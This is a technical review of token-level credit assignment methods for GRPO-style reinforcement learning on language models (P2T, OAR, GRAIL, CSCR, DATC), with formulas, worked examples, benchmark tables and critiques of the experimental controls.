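| −0.2 | 0.93 | −0.93 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

With the softmax, the most helpful token in a bad step gets the largest penalty, as also happens in the method of Koo and colleagues. Absolute shares penalize the harmful and helpful tokens equally in a bad step, and in a good step they reward a harmful token more than a neutral one. Only the signed variant ranks the tokens correctly in both steps, but it scored 52.6 in the revised paper, against 53.8 for absolute shares. The paper suggests that positive and negative bonuses may not balance within a step. The gap may also be due to chance or to unreliable signs in the gradient estimates.

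P2T then adds the token reward to the ordinary GRPO advantage Â, which comes from checking the final answer:

Âᵢ = Â + c · rᵢ.

P2T does not use reward-to-go, so a token's bonus affects only that token. Suppose a step can begin with "Therefore" or "So", and its score is 0.8 either way. If "Therefore" has 20% of the absolute influence and "So" would have 5%, their rewards with η = 0.5 are 0.88 and 0.82. Every such sample pushes the model towards "Therefore", although the choice has no effect on the step's quality. Return equivalence does not prevent this, because P2T, like PRIME, adds to the outcome reward.

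The paper defends keeping the full step reward for every token because this limits the damage when gradient estimates are noisy. In a 100-token step with η = 0.5, the average bonus is only 0.5% of the step's score, and a token with 20% of the influence gets 10% extra.

### P2T's results

The main experiments compare GRPO using only the final answer with GRPO plus P2T. The table shows average accuracy on the seven mathematics tests.

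| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

P2T also raised a vision-language model's average score on five tests from 54.9 to 57.5. P2T outperformed GRPO in all 40 model-test pairs. In a separate run with a 1.5B model, it reached GRPO's best accuracy on AIME25 in a quarter to a third of the steps.

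In these comparisons, P2T has an advantage apart from its token bonus, because its process reward model supplies information that plain GRPO lacks. A fairer control gives every token in a step the step's own score, without a token bonus. The paper reports this control for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it raised accuracy from 48.0 to 50.6, and adding the token bonus raised it to 53.8. So 2.6 of the 5.8 points come from the step scores and 3.2 from the split among tokens. The choice of process reward model matters about as much, since P2T's accuracy ranged from 50.0 to 53.8 across the three the researchers tried.

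A gain of 3.2 points is surprisingly large for such small bonuses. It also hardly depends on their size, as accuracy was 53.5 with η = 0.25, 53.8 with 0.5, 53.4 with 0.75 and 53.2 with 1. With η = 0.25, the average bonus in a 100-token step is a quarter of a percent of the step's score, yet this gives almost the whole gain. The influence may be concentrated on a few tokens, which would get much larger bonuses. Or the step-score control may have been an unlucky run. The paper doesn't report how much repeated runs differ.

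It is also unclear which formula produced the results. The token-reward formula changed between the two versions of the paper, and the weight c for Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 0.1 to 1, yet every benchmark score reported in both versions for the table's five settings is identical. Both versions also report the pair of scores 52.6 and 53.8, but in the proceedings it compares a single gradient with integrated gradients for estimating the influence, and in the revision it compares signed with absolute shares. The revision may correct the description of the same runs, but readers cannot tell from the paper. This makes it hard to draw conclusions, especially from the signed variant's score.

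P2T also outperformed two other token-level methods when all three started from the same model, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and programming. P2T averaged 40.7 over six tests, compared with 36.0 for PRIME and 38.4 for SPRO, which bases token rewards on how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. But neither PRIME nor SPRO uses a reward model trained on step labels, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of better information from that of better credit assignment.

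The same problem affects another experiment, which used P2T to further train two models that had already had outcome-based training. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, gained 6.8 points on AIME24 and 12.1 on Minerva Math. The paper attributes most of this to finer credit because the training data were the same, but the process reward model was new. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that P2T performed about as well as GRPO in an outside comparison using an ordinary reward model and general instructions.

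## OAR, GRAIL and CSCR: weights from a token's influence on the final answer

In mathematics training, the program that checks the final answer has no gradient, and without a reward model there is no score to split among tokens. Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR), Gradient-Reweighted Advantage (GRAIL) and Counterfactual Sensitivity Credit Reallocation (CSCR), all from 2026, therefore use the policy's own probabilities. Each method computes one advantage per response, as GRPO does, and multiplies it by a different weight at each token. The weights are never negative, so the checker's result still determines whether tokens gain or lose probability.

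### How OAR measures influence

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, measure how much the model's answer depends on each token of its solution. OAR has two versions. The perturbation version, OAR-P, replaces one token with a padding token, keeps the rest of the text, and runs the model again. The token's influence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answer probabilities before the replacement (P) and after it (Pₜ):

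Iₜ = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Pₜ(v)].

Suppose the model gives the answer 36 a probability of 0.9 and the answer 38 a probability of 0.1. If masking the "3" in "12 × 3" makes both answers equally likely, the influence of "3" is 0.37. If masking "Well" changes the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11, its influence is about 0.0005.

Li and colleagues show that masking a token cannot change the probability of a correct answer by more than √(Iₜ/2). If Iₜ is close to zero, masking the token therefore barely changes that probability, as long as the rest of the text stays the same. But a decisive early step can score low if later lines repeat its result, a problem shared by other methods that delete parts of a finished response. Because Iₜ is a divergence, it is also never negative, so a token that made the right answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely.

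OAR-P has to evaluate the response again for every token. The gradient version, OAR-G, instead adds a little random noise to all the token embeddings and computes the divergence between the clean and the noisy answer probabilities. If gₜ is the gradient of this divergence with respect to the embedding eₜ, the influence is |gₜ · eₜ|. The noise is needed because without it the divergence would be at its minimum of zero, where the gradient is also zero. But it also makes the score partly random. When the noise is small, gₜ is a linear function of the noise, so an influential token scores below a tenth of its typical (root-mean-square) value about 8% of the time. These errors don't favour particular tokens, so they should average out over many responses.

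Both versions take the logarithm of 1 + Iₜ and rescale it within the response, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. If Îₜ is the rescaled influence, the raw weight is

- Îₜ / τ, if Îₜ is below the threshold τ
- 1 + β(Îₜ − τ)/(1 − τ), if it is not.

OAR then divides the weights by their mean. Li and colleagues use τ = 0.4 and β = 2. A response with four tokens might get these weights:

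| Rescaled influence | Raw weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.67 |

### The aliased-credit argument

Li and colleagues justify OAR by assuming that a response's advantage A is a sum of hidden contributions a₁ + … + a_T, one from each token. GRPO's update for token t is then

A ∇log πₜ = aₜ ∇log πₜ + (sum of the other tokens' contributions) ∇log πₜ.

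They call the last term aliased credit and treat it as noise, whose variance can be much larger than that of aₜ.

The argument needs a split of A in which the other tokens' contributions are noise for token t, so an arbitrary split, such as assigning all of A to the last token, isn't enough. For text, the true advantages provide a suitable split, so the hidden contributions do exist. They sum to R − V(s₀), the response's score minus the expected score for the prompt. The advantages of earlier tokens don't depend on the choice of token t, and those of later tokens average zero whatever the choice was. The advantages are also uncorrelated, so the variance claim holds for them. If 500 tokens have equally variable advantages, the shared credit has 500 times the variance of a single token's advantage.

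The argument does not hold for every split. Suppose the first of two directions decides whether a response succeeds, because the model always writes the matching second one. An equal split assigns half the point to the second direction. By the argument, that half would be noise in the first direction's update, even though the first direction caused it.

A larger problem is that OAR does not remove the aliased credit. It multiplies aₜ and the other contributions by the same weight, so the signal-to-noise ratio at each token stays the same. Li and colleagues prove that the noise nearly vanishes at a token with no influence, but dividing by the mean moves the lost weight to other tokens and increases the noise there. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated and similar in size, the variance of the whole update is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 4 for four equal weights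 and 8.1 for the weights in the table.

The extra noise is worthwhile if the fourth token is the one that matters, because its signal grows by a factor of 2.67 while the standard deviation of the noise grows by a factor of 1.42. If the weights were placed randomly, the signal would stay the same on average and the update would get noisier.

### Evidence for OAR

To test the placement, Li and colleagues took 500 solutions, replaced a token with the model's second choice, and let the model finish. They labelled the token causal if the answer changed from right to wrong. There were more causal tokens among those with the highest OAR scores than among those where the model was most uncertain. This check is stronger than masking because the model rewrites the later text, but a single new continuation can also fail by chance.

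The training experiments used two 7B Qwen2.5 models and one 1.5B model, and sampled eight responses per problem, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The 7B models were tested on AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC23, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and the 1.5B model on three of these. The averages for the 7B models include the share of AIME and AMC problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| Weights | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
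|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| By uncertainty | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

OAR-P gained about two points over GRPO with each model, while random weights gained nothing. This suggests that it matters which tokens get the larger weights, but the random weights are not a well-matched control. They were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues do not mention dividing by the mean, so the average update may have been half as large. OAR's weights can also be much more uneven. KTAE, which credits tokens associated with correct answers, averaged 59.0 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost as much as OAR. Some of its scores come from the KTAE paper, however. Li and colleagues do not report repeated training runs. Training took 1.4 times as long per token with OAR-G as with GRPO, and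 4.2 times as long with OAR-P.

The benefit also depends on the threshold τ. On MATH-500, where GRPO scored 75.8, OAR-G scored 78.1 with τ = 0.3, 74.2 with 0.7 and 70.1 with 1. With τ = 0, training became unstable and the score fell to 61.3. This is puzzling because at τ = 0 the largest weight is at most three times the smallest, so this setting should be the closest to GRPO.

### GRAIL's gradient weights

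Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, use a more direct gradient without random noise. They take the log-probability of the answer that the model wrote, whether right or wrong, and compute its gradient gₜ with respect to each token's embedding. The token's score is

sₜ = ‖gₜ ⊙ eₜ‖,

where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length of the result. Grad2Reward adds up the same products instead. If the products are +3 and −3, Grad2Reward's attribution is 0, while GRAIL's score is 4.2. GRAIL's score therefore measures how strongly the answer responds to changes in the embedding, but not whether the token made the answer more likely.

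A few tokens have scores thousands of times higher than most others, so GRAIL takes logarithms and standardizes them within the response. With zₜ as the number of standard deviations above the mean, the weight is

wₜ = 1 + 0.5 zₜ, limited to the range 0.5 to 5.

A token two standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of 2, and any token more than one standard deviation below it gets 0.5. Pala and colleagues then set some weights by hand, giving 5 to the tokens of the final answer and 1 to the marker around the answer and everything after it. A reasoning token would have to be eight standard deviations above the mean to reach 5, so in practice only the answer gets this weight. Part of any gain could come from these hand-set weights instead of the gradient scores, and the experiments do not test the hand-set weights alone.

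In a wrong response, high-scoring tokens lose the most probability. If a solution states that 12 × 3 = 38, the final answer depends on the correct "12" and "3" as well as the wrong "38", so GRAIL may penalize all three.

### GRAIL's results

Pala and colleagues trained five models on DeepMath-103K with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC23, AIME 2024, College Math, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math, with three attempts per problem.

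| Model | GRPO | GRAIL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.20 | 58.86 | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.72 | 62.04 | 4.32 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 19.27 | 22.88 | 3.61 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 23.00 | 26.82 | 3.82 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.18 | 50.73 | 2.55 |

The Qwen3 results above come from a variant that applies the weights only to wrong responses. With weights on all responses, the averages were 58.15 and 58.79, which reduces the 8B model's gain from 4.32 points to 1.07. With weights on correct responses only, the 4B model scored 53.33, below GRPO, and the 8B model scored 58.20. Pala and colleagues conclude that GRAIL is better at finding errors than at finding decisive correct steps. They used the benchmarks they report to choose the best variant, which probably overstates the gain.

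The GRAIL paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁸ from the 30 pairs of models and benchmarks. But each model's six scores come from the same two training runs, and the paper lists a single random seed. The test therefore shows that these GRAIL models were better, but not that another run would give the same result. If the methods were equally good and each model were counted once, all five models would show gains by chance about 3% of the time. The small AIME 2024 test accounts for 1.85 points of the 8B model's gain.

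There is no random-weight control, but another experiment partly tests whether the placement of the weights matters. Pala and colleagues computed the gradient at later layers of Qwen3-4B, which changes the tokens' scores but not the formula for the weights. Accuracy fell steadily, from 58.15 with the input embeddings to 53.41 with the second-to-last layer. Placement therefore seems to matter, though each setting had only one run.

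They also trained the Qwen3 models with OAR-G. It scored 2.2 points higher than GRPO at 4B and 2.0 points lower at 8B. Either OAR-G's benefit was unreliable in this set-up, or the results vary by a couple of points between runs.

GRAIL's weights are also highest in the first and last tenth of the reasoning, largely regardless of content. Pala and colleagues attribute this to the model's attention, since every later token can attend to the opening, and the last lines come right before the answer. Wrong responses have higher weights in the middle than correct ones do. They suggest that these higher weights mark the errors, but they did not compare the weights with the locations of known mistakes.

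### CSCR and the wording of a solution

In *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, He, Wu and Wang (2026) take a finished solution and add a statement to the prompt that the solution is either correct and brilliant or wrong and terrible. They calculate how much each statement changes the log-probability of every token the model wrote. A token's sensitivity s is the larger of the two absolute changes.

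In 400 solutions, large changes were most common for words such as "The", "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and arithmetic signs hardly changed. Over 91% of the tokens that responded to both statements moved in the same direction both times, although the statements were opposites. He et al. conclude that sensitivity reflects how replaceable a word is, and that its sign contains little information about correctness.

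They tested the sign by using it as credit, with the true answer in the prompt. When a token's log-probability changed by more than a threshold, the sign of the change replaced the sign of the response's advantage. This reversed the credit of only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but every run collapsed within about 30 updates. The models began to repeat one sentence endlessly, usually one starting with "The". In the 400 solutions, the praising prompt had caused 8,328 large increases in the probability of this common word and 4,652 large decreases. A consistent push towards a useless token can therefore ruin a policy even if it affects few positions. The test is harsher than OAR or GRAIL, which always keep the sign of the advantage.

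CSCR itself uses only the size of the change. The weight is 1 if s is below 0.05, and otherwise

w = 1 − 0.2 (1 − exp[−10 (s − 0.05)]).

A token with s = 0.15 gets 0.87, and the weight never falls below 0.8. CSCR then divides by the mean, as OAR does.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with responses of up to 20,480 tokens and tested them on AMC23, SMT 2025 and three years of AIME, with 32 attempts per problem. The average scores were as follows.

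| Model | Before training | GRPO | CSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 49.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6 | 71.2 | 73.3 |

CSCR beat GRPO on all ten combinations of model and test. For the smaller model, its lead over GRPO was more than three times GRPO's gain over the untrained model, which is surprisingly large for such a mild change. At most about 18% of tokens were sensitive in the 400 solutions, so CSCR lowers a token's weight by no more than 20% and raises it by no more than about 4%. CSCR's responses also grew to about 11,500 tokens, against at most 10,000 for GRPO, and longer reasoning may account for part of the lead. He and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor a random-weight control.

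### Are these opposite methods?

OAR and GRAIL give more weight to tokens with high scores, and CSCR gives them less. But the scores measure different relationships.

| Method | What changes | What it measures | Weight of high-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR | The token (or noise in the embeddings) | The answer's probabilities | Higher |
| GRAIL | The token's embedding | The probability of the written answer | Higher |
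| CSCR | A statement in the prompt | The token's own probability | Lower |

A word like "So" may be very sensitive to praise in the prompt but have almost no influence on the answer. OAR and CSCR would then both move weight away from "So" and towards the numbers. The two methods use sensitivity in opposite ways, but may credit the same tokens. Nobody seems to have compared their scores on the same responses.

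The CSCR experiments include a true reversal, in which He and colleagues raised the weights of the sensitive tokens by up to 20% instead of lowering them. This still outperformed GRPO, but by less than lowering the weights did. Correct placement cannot explain both gains, because the two changes move the same tokens' weights in opposite directions. The GRPO run may have been unlucky, or small changes in the weights may help for reasons unrelated to credit. Lowering the weights by up to 50% made training collapse, and raising them by up to 50% brought little improvement.

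Gradient size offers another explanation. If a token has probability p, the total size of its update to the model's output scores is proportional to 2(1 − p). That is 0.02 for a digit with probability 0.99 and 1.4 for a "Wait" with probability 0.3, or 70 times as much. *Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2025) finds that a few tokens with very large gradients can dominate GRPO's updates. Replaceable words probably tend to have lower probabilities, so CSCR may work by restraining these high-gradient tokens. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) reduces extreme token updates without measuring any influence on the answer.

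This also means that normalizing the weights doesn't fully separate redistribution from a change in the size of the update. *ARCA* (2026) makes the weights sum to one for that purpose, but moving weight from "Wait" to a digit shrinks the update even when the sum stays the same.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

One control keeps a method's weights but shuffles them among the tokens of each response. This preserves how uneven the weights are but removes their connection to the tokens' content. Shuffling only among tokens with similar probabilities would also preserve the effect of gradient size. If the method still outperformed this second control, its advantage could not come only from restraining large gradients.

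Reducing every token's update by the same factor tests whether smaller updates are enough to produce a method's gains. *GAW-PO* (2026) runs this control in preference training, where its weights reduce the penalty on tokens of the rejected response. Multiplying the penalty on every such token by the average weight, 0.489, recovered much of the improvement in stability. The method's own weights scored 2.09 points higher than this uniform reduction and 3.36 points higher than random weights. Smaller updates and better choices of which tokens to reduce both seem to have helped.

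*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) masks parts of a solution and gives more weight to those whose removal lowers the answer's probability. Reversing these weights hurt performance, which the paper presents as confirmation that the method finds real causes. Alone, this result shows only that the placement of the weights mattered, since the reversed weights could also have done harm by favouring tokens with large gradients. The method did not help with code, where correctness depends on many parts of a program rather than one final answer.

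A first step that takes little compute would be to score the same solutions with both OAR and CSCR. If CSCR mostly reduces the weight of tokens with little influence on the answer, both methods' gains could come from better placement of the weights. If it often reduces the weight of influential tokens, that explanation is unlikely to hold for both methods.

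## Direction-Aware Token Credit: a comparison with shuffled weights

Hu and colleagues compared their method, Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), with a version that had shuffled weights, and with RED and P2T. DATC gets its information from a reward model, as RED and P2T do. Like OAR, it keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole response and multiplies it by a weight for each token.

An input gradient, as in P2T, estimates how much a token in the text affected the score. But training makes the sampled token more or less likely rather than removing it, and the other candidates for that position together lose or gain the same amount of probability. A token can help the score and still be worse than the candidates it competes with. DATC therefore estimates whether this change in probabilities would raise the score.

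### From an input gradient to a change in probability

The policy gives every candidate token a number called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. DATC compares two directions in which the logits can move.

One is the reward gradient g, which points towards a higher reward-model score. The reward model takes a specific token as input, not a list of probabilities, so an ordinary gradient can't pass through the random choice of token. Hu and colleagues use a standard workaround called a straight-through estimate. They score the actual response but compute the gradient as if the input were the average embedding of all candidates, weighted by probability. If f is the gradient of the score at the sampled token's embedding and W_b is the embedding of candidate b, then the slope v(b) = f · W_b estimates how much candidate b would add to the score. The entry for b in the reward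 gradient is

g(b) = p(b) [v(b) − v̄] / σ,

where p(b) is the candidate's probability, v̄ is the average slope under the policy, and σ is the scale by which GRPO divides the rewards in a group.

The other direction, k, makes the sampled token more likely. Its entry is 1 − p(b) for the sampled token and −p(b) for every other candidate. GRPO moves the logits along k when the response's advantage A is positive and against k when A is negative. The credit of the token is the inner product of the two directions:

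d = Σ_b g(b) k(b).

If d is positive, making the token more likely should raise the score. GRPO's step at that position should change the score in proportion to A × d, so penalizing a token with a negative d should also raise the score.

Suppose the policy is completing "You should … a doctor" with one of three words, and σ is 1.

| Candidate | Probability | Slope v | Reward gradient g | Credit d if sampled | Credit without direction |
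|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| see | 0.5 | +3 | +0.80 | +0.57 | 0.65 |
| call | 0.3 | +1 | −0.12 | −0.35 | 0.93 |
| ignore | 0.2 | −2 | −0.68 | −0.91 | 1.05 |

The average slope is 1.4. If the policy wrote "call", then k is −0.5 for "see", +0.7 for "call" and −0.2 for "ignore", and the credit is

0.80 × (−0.5) + (−0.12) × 0.7 + (−0.68) × (−0.2) = −0.35.

Measured against a null token with a slope of zero, "call" helped the score. Its credit is negative because making it more likely takes probability away from "see", which is better. (The last column belongs to a control experiment described below.)

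The credit measures the value of one update, which can differ from the quality of the token when the token is rare. Suppose a good token has probability 0.6 and a slope 1.0 above the average, a slightly better token has probability 0.1 and a slope 1.2 above the average, and a bad token has probability 0.3 and a slope 2.4 below the average. The best token gets a credit of −0.04, because reinforcing it pulls down the common good token more than the bad one. DATC may therefore be slow to reinforce good tokens that the policy rarely samples.

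### The weights and their cap

DATC turns the credits into weights with a softmax over the T tokens of the response:

wₜ = T · exp(A dₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(A dₛ / τ).

Token t then gets the advantage A wₜ. The weights are positive and average one, so every token in a good response is still reinforced and every token in a bad one is still penalized. The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. It starts at 1, and DATC raises it until no weight exceeds a cap λ. In the experiments, the weights must also stay above 1/λ, so with the main setting of λ = 4 they lie between 0.25 and 4. A few formatting tokens, such as line breaks and the end marker, always have a weight of 1.

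Hu and colleagues standardize the credits within each response before applying the softmax. This keeps the gradient's scale from determining how uneven the weights are, but a response with tiny differences in credit can then get weights as uneven as those of a response with large differences.

DATC's weights depend on the sign of the advantage, unlike OAR's. Suppose a three-token response has credits of +0.7, 0 and −0.7, with τ = 1.

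| Credit d | Weight if A = +1 | Weight if A = −1 | Average update over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.7 | 1.72 | 0.42 | +0.65 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| −0.7 | 0.42 | 1.72 | −0.65 |

A token that appears equally often in good and bad responses gets an average update of zero under GRPO, but under DATC it becomes more likely if its credit is usually positive. In effect, DATC adds the reward model's local preference between words to the comparison between whole responses. This speeds up learning if the preference is right. If the gradient wrongly favours a phrase in response after response, the phrase becomes more likely even though it doesn't raise the reward, and more samples won't correct this error.

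### What the local-gain result proves

Hu and colleagues derive the weights by maximizing the predicted gain in score minus a penalty for uneven weights. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence between the tokens' shares of the update and equal shares. Since GRPO's equal weights are allowed and have no penalty, the predicted gain with the best weights is at least as large as with GRPO's. In the three-token example with A = +1, the average of weight times credit is about 0.30, compared with 0 for equal weights.

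This proof is correct, but it would hold for any set of credits. Even if the credits were random numbers, the same weighting rule would maximize the gain calculated from them. The proof therefore shows that DATC uses its credits well, but not that the credits are accurate.

The prediction is also first-order, so it is reliable only for small changes, and replacing one word's embedding with another's can be a large change. It keeps the rest of the response fixed, but the policy would often continue differently after a different word, and a token's true advantage averages over those continuations.

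Finally, the result treats the logits at each position as independent. In a real model, all positions share the same parameters, so an update for one token also moves the logits elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Hu and colleagues took one training step with DATC and one with GRPO from the same checkpoint for each of 100 batches. They used the reward gradient to estimate how much each actual parameter change would raise the score. DATC had the larger estimated gain in all 100 batches. The gain predicted with independent logits had a rank correlation of 0.62 with this estimate and explained about a third of its variation.

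Sharing parameters evidently doesn't cancel the predicted advantage. But both sides of this comparison use the same gradient, so it could not detect a gradient that favours the wrong words. Detecting that would require sampling and scoring new responses after each step.

### Results in four settings

The experiments use general instructions from UltraFeedback and frozen Skywork reward models. Each run trained a small set of added parameters (LoRA) instead of the full model, over 250 rounds of eight prompts with eight responses each. The "Base" models were first trained briefly on example answers. The reward score below is the average on 256 held-out prompts. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answer to a fixed reference answer. For DATC, the table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

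| Model | Reward, GRPO | Reward, DATC | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 10.87 | 13.35 ± 0.16 | 37.39 | 49.57 ± 1.12 | 28.49 | 39.31 ± 1.79 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 13.75 | 14.43 ± 0.09 | 72.80 | 73.66 ± 1.59 | 73.60 | 74.86 ± 1.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 4.55 | 11.80 ± 0.39 | 9.73 | 12.58 ± 0.85 | 2.83 | 5.10 ± 0.48 |
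| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.61 | 24.73 ± 1.04 | 21.61 | 27.08 ± 1.25 | 8.41 | 9.35 ± 0.63 |

DATC scored higher in every comparison, including on a fourth test, MT-Bench. GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10 on that test, and DATC led by 0.05 to 0.32 points. DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time than GRPO. The gain in judged quality is large only for Qwen3-14B-Base. For Qwen3-14B-Instruct, the leads on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's runs.

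Answer length is unlikely to explain the large gain. Judges tend to favour longer answers, but DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's late in training for both Base models. A bigger concern is that DATC follows the gradient of the same reward model that then measures its success. For Llama-3.1-8B-Base, the reward score rose by 7.25 points, while the two win rates rose by less than three percentage points each. Much of this extra reward may come from features that raise the reward score without making GPT-4.1 more likely to prefer the answer.

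### The comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base

Hu and colleagues compared the methods only on Qwen3-14B-Base, where DATC has its largest leads over GRPO on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. All runs used the same starting checkpoint and training settings.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00 | 3.15 | 6.53 | 3.75 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 | 7.70 | 10.87 |
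| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 | 7.66 | 10.96 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 | 6.93 | 6.14 |
| DATC | 49.57 | 39.31 | 7.99 | 13.35 |
| DATC, shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 | 7.51 | 10.73 |
| DATC, no direction | 1.53 | 1.23 | 2.71 | −4.02 |

People preferred DATC too. For each of 120 new prompts, seven evaluators picked the best of four anonymous responses, and the response with the most votes won. DATC won 78 prompts, GRPO 20, P2T 18 and RED 4.

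The cap noticeably affects DATC's AlpacaEval score, which was 41.49 with λ = 2 and 45.96 with λ = 8. If the researchers chose λ = 4 because of these scores, DATC's lead in the table is somewhat too large. DATC still beat GRPO on all four measures with each of the three caps.

### Shuffled weights

The shuffled version computes DATC's weights as usual, then randomly permutes them within each response. The weights stay just as uneven but are no longer related to the tokens they multiply. With shuffled weights, the model ended slightly below GRPO on every measure, so DATC's advantage over GRPO can't come from uneven weights alone.

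Shuffling DATC's weights is a better control than the random weights in the OAR experiments, because it keeps the same set of weights. But it changes the size of the update as well as its placement. Both g and k shrink towards zero when one candidate is almost certain, so DATC's highest and lowest weights tend to fall on tokens where the policy is uncertain. Shuffling moves many of these weights to nearly certain tokens, which have small gradients.

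Shuffled weights score slightly below GRPO, by about as much as one would expect from added noise. With weights between 0.25 and 4 and a mean of 1, the average squared weight is at most 3.25, so random placement can raise the variance of the update to about three times GRPO's if the tokens' gradients are similar in size. The 4.8-point drop on AlpacaEval may be real, but the 1.5-point drop on Arena-Hard is within the variation between DATC's runs. Shuffling produces random errors, which favour no particular token and partly average out, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when an attribution makes the same error every time.

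### Weights without direction

The second control comes closer to that case. An inner product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Hu and colleagues dropped the cosine and used the product of the lengths, ‖g‖ ‖k‖, as the credit. The resulting policy was worse than the original base model, which had a reward of −2.54 and an MT-Bench score of 6.76.

They conclude that direction is essential to DATC's gains. This is true, but the control also favors tokens with long vectors, besides removing information. A product of lengths is never negative, and the method still multiplies it by the advantage before the softmax. Tokens with long vectors therefore get extra reinforcement in good responses and a reduced penalty in bad ones, so on average they gain probability whether or not they help.

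These tend to be the unlikely tokens, because k is longer when the sampled token was less probable. In the doctor example, "ignore" is the worst and least likely word, yet it gets the highest credit without direction (1.05), while "see" gets the lowest (0.65). Each update would tend to make unlikely words more likely, which probably explains why the text broke down. The real credits don't have this tendency. If the slopes don't depend on which word the policy chose, the credits average to zero over the candidates. In the example, 0.5 × 0.57 − 0.3 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.91 is zero apart from rounding.

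In the CSCR experiments, a consistent push towards useless tokens had already ruined a policy. The same kind of push apparently caused the collapse here, even though every response kept its sign and its average advantage. The collapse is weaker evidence against using gradient size as a weight. In Grad2Reward's experiments, variants based on gradient size scored about as well as GRPO. A fairer control would multiply the standardized lengths by the absolute value of the advantage, so that unlikely tokens get the same weight in good and bad responses.

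Weights that depend on the sign of the advantage don't always cause harm. *TIDE* (Zhang, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses them to encourage exploration in mathematics training. In correct solutions, it gives more weight to tokens where the policy is unsure what to write and has moved away from its reference model. In wrong solutions, it gives more weight to tokens where the policy is unsure but hasn't moved away. Averaged over three training runs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way solved 60.0% of AIME 2024 problems, against 50.0% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

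But TIDE probably shifts weight much less than the DATC control does. It scores a token by multiplying the distance from the reference model, which is at most 1, by the policy's uncertainty as a share of the maximum possible. When the policy is split evenly between two words in a vocabulary of 150,000, that share is about 0.06. Unless TIDE uses a small power of this share, a token at that position gets at most about 12% more weight than one with a score of zero. In the DATC control, one token's weight can be 16 times another's.

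### How Hu and colleagues ran RED and P2T

The comparison with RED and P2T is less informative than the two controls. Hu and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and their appendix describes them only as baselines built on prefix-score differences (RED) and input gradients (P2T). It lists the shared training settings but gives no formula, method-specific settings or tuning procedure for RED or P2T, but for DATC they report results with three values of λ.

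These details matter for RED because Li and colleagues, who developed it, tested it with PPO and RLOO, not GRPO. Without a value network, one has to decide whether a token's credit is its own change in score or the sum of all later changes, and what baseline to subtract. In the film-review example, using only the token's own change would penalize "not" in "not bad" every time. Li and colleagues also say that the best mix of token rewards and the ordinary final reward differs between tasks and takes several experiments to find.

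RED's result here may therefore mean that this reward model's scores for unfinished responses are misleading, or that RED was a poor fit for GRPO in the form the paper used. The margin by which RED trails GRPO also varies oddly, from 24 points on AlpacaEval to 6 on Arena-Hard.

P2T also needed adapting, because it splits the score of a reasoning step, and a preference reward model scores only the whole response. If Hu and colleagues treated the response as a single step and kept P2T's default bonus strength of 0.5, the average bonus per token in a 500-token response would be 0.1% of the reward. P2T would then differ very little from GRPO, and the two methods did score almost the same.

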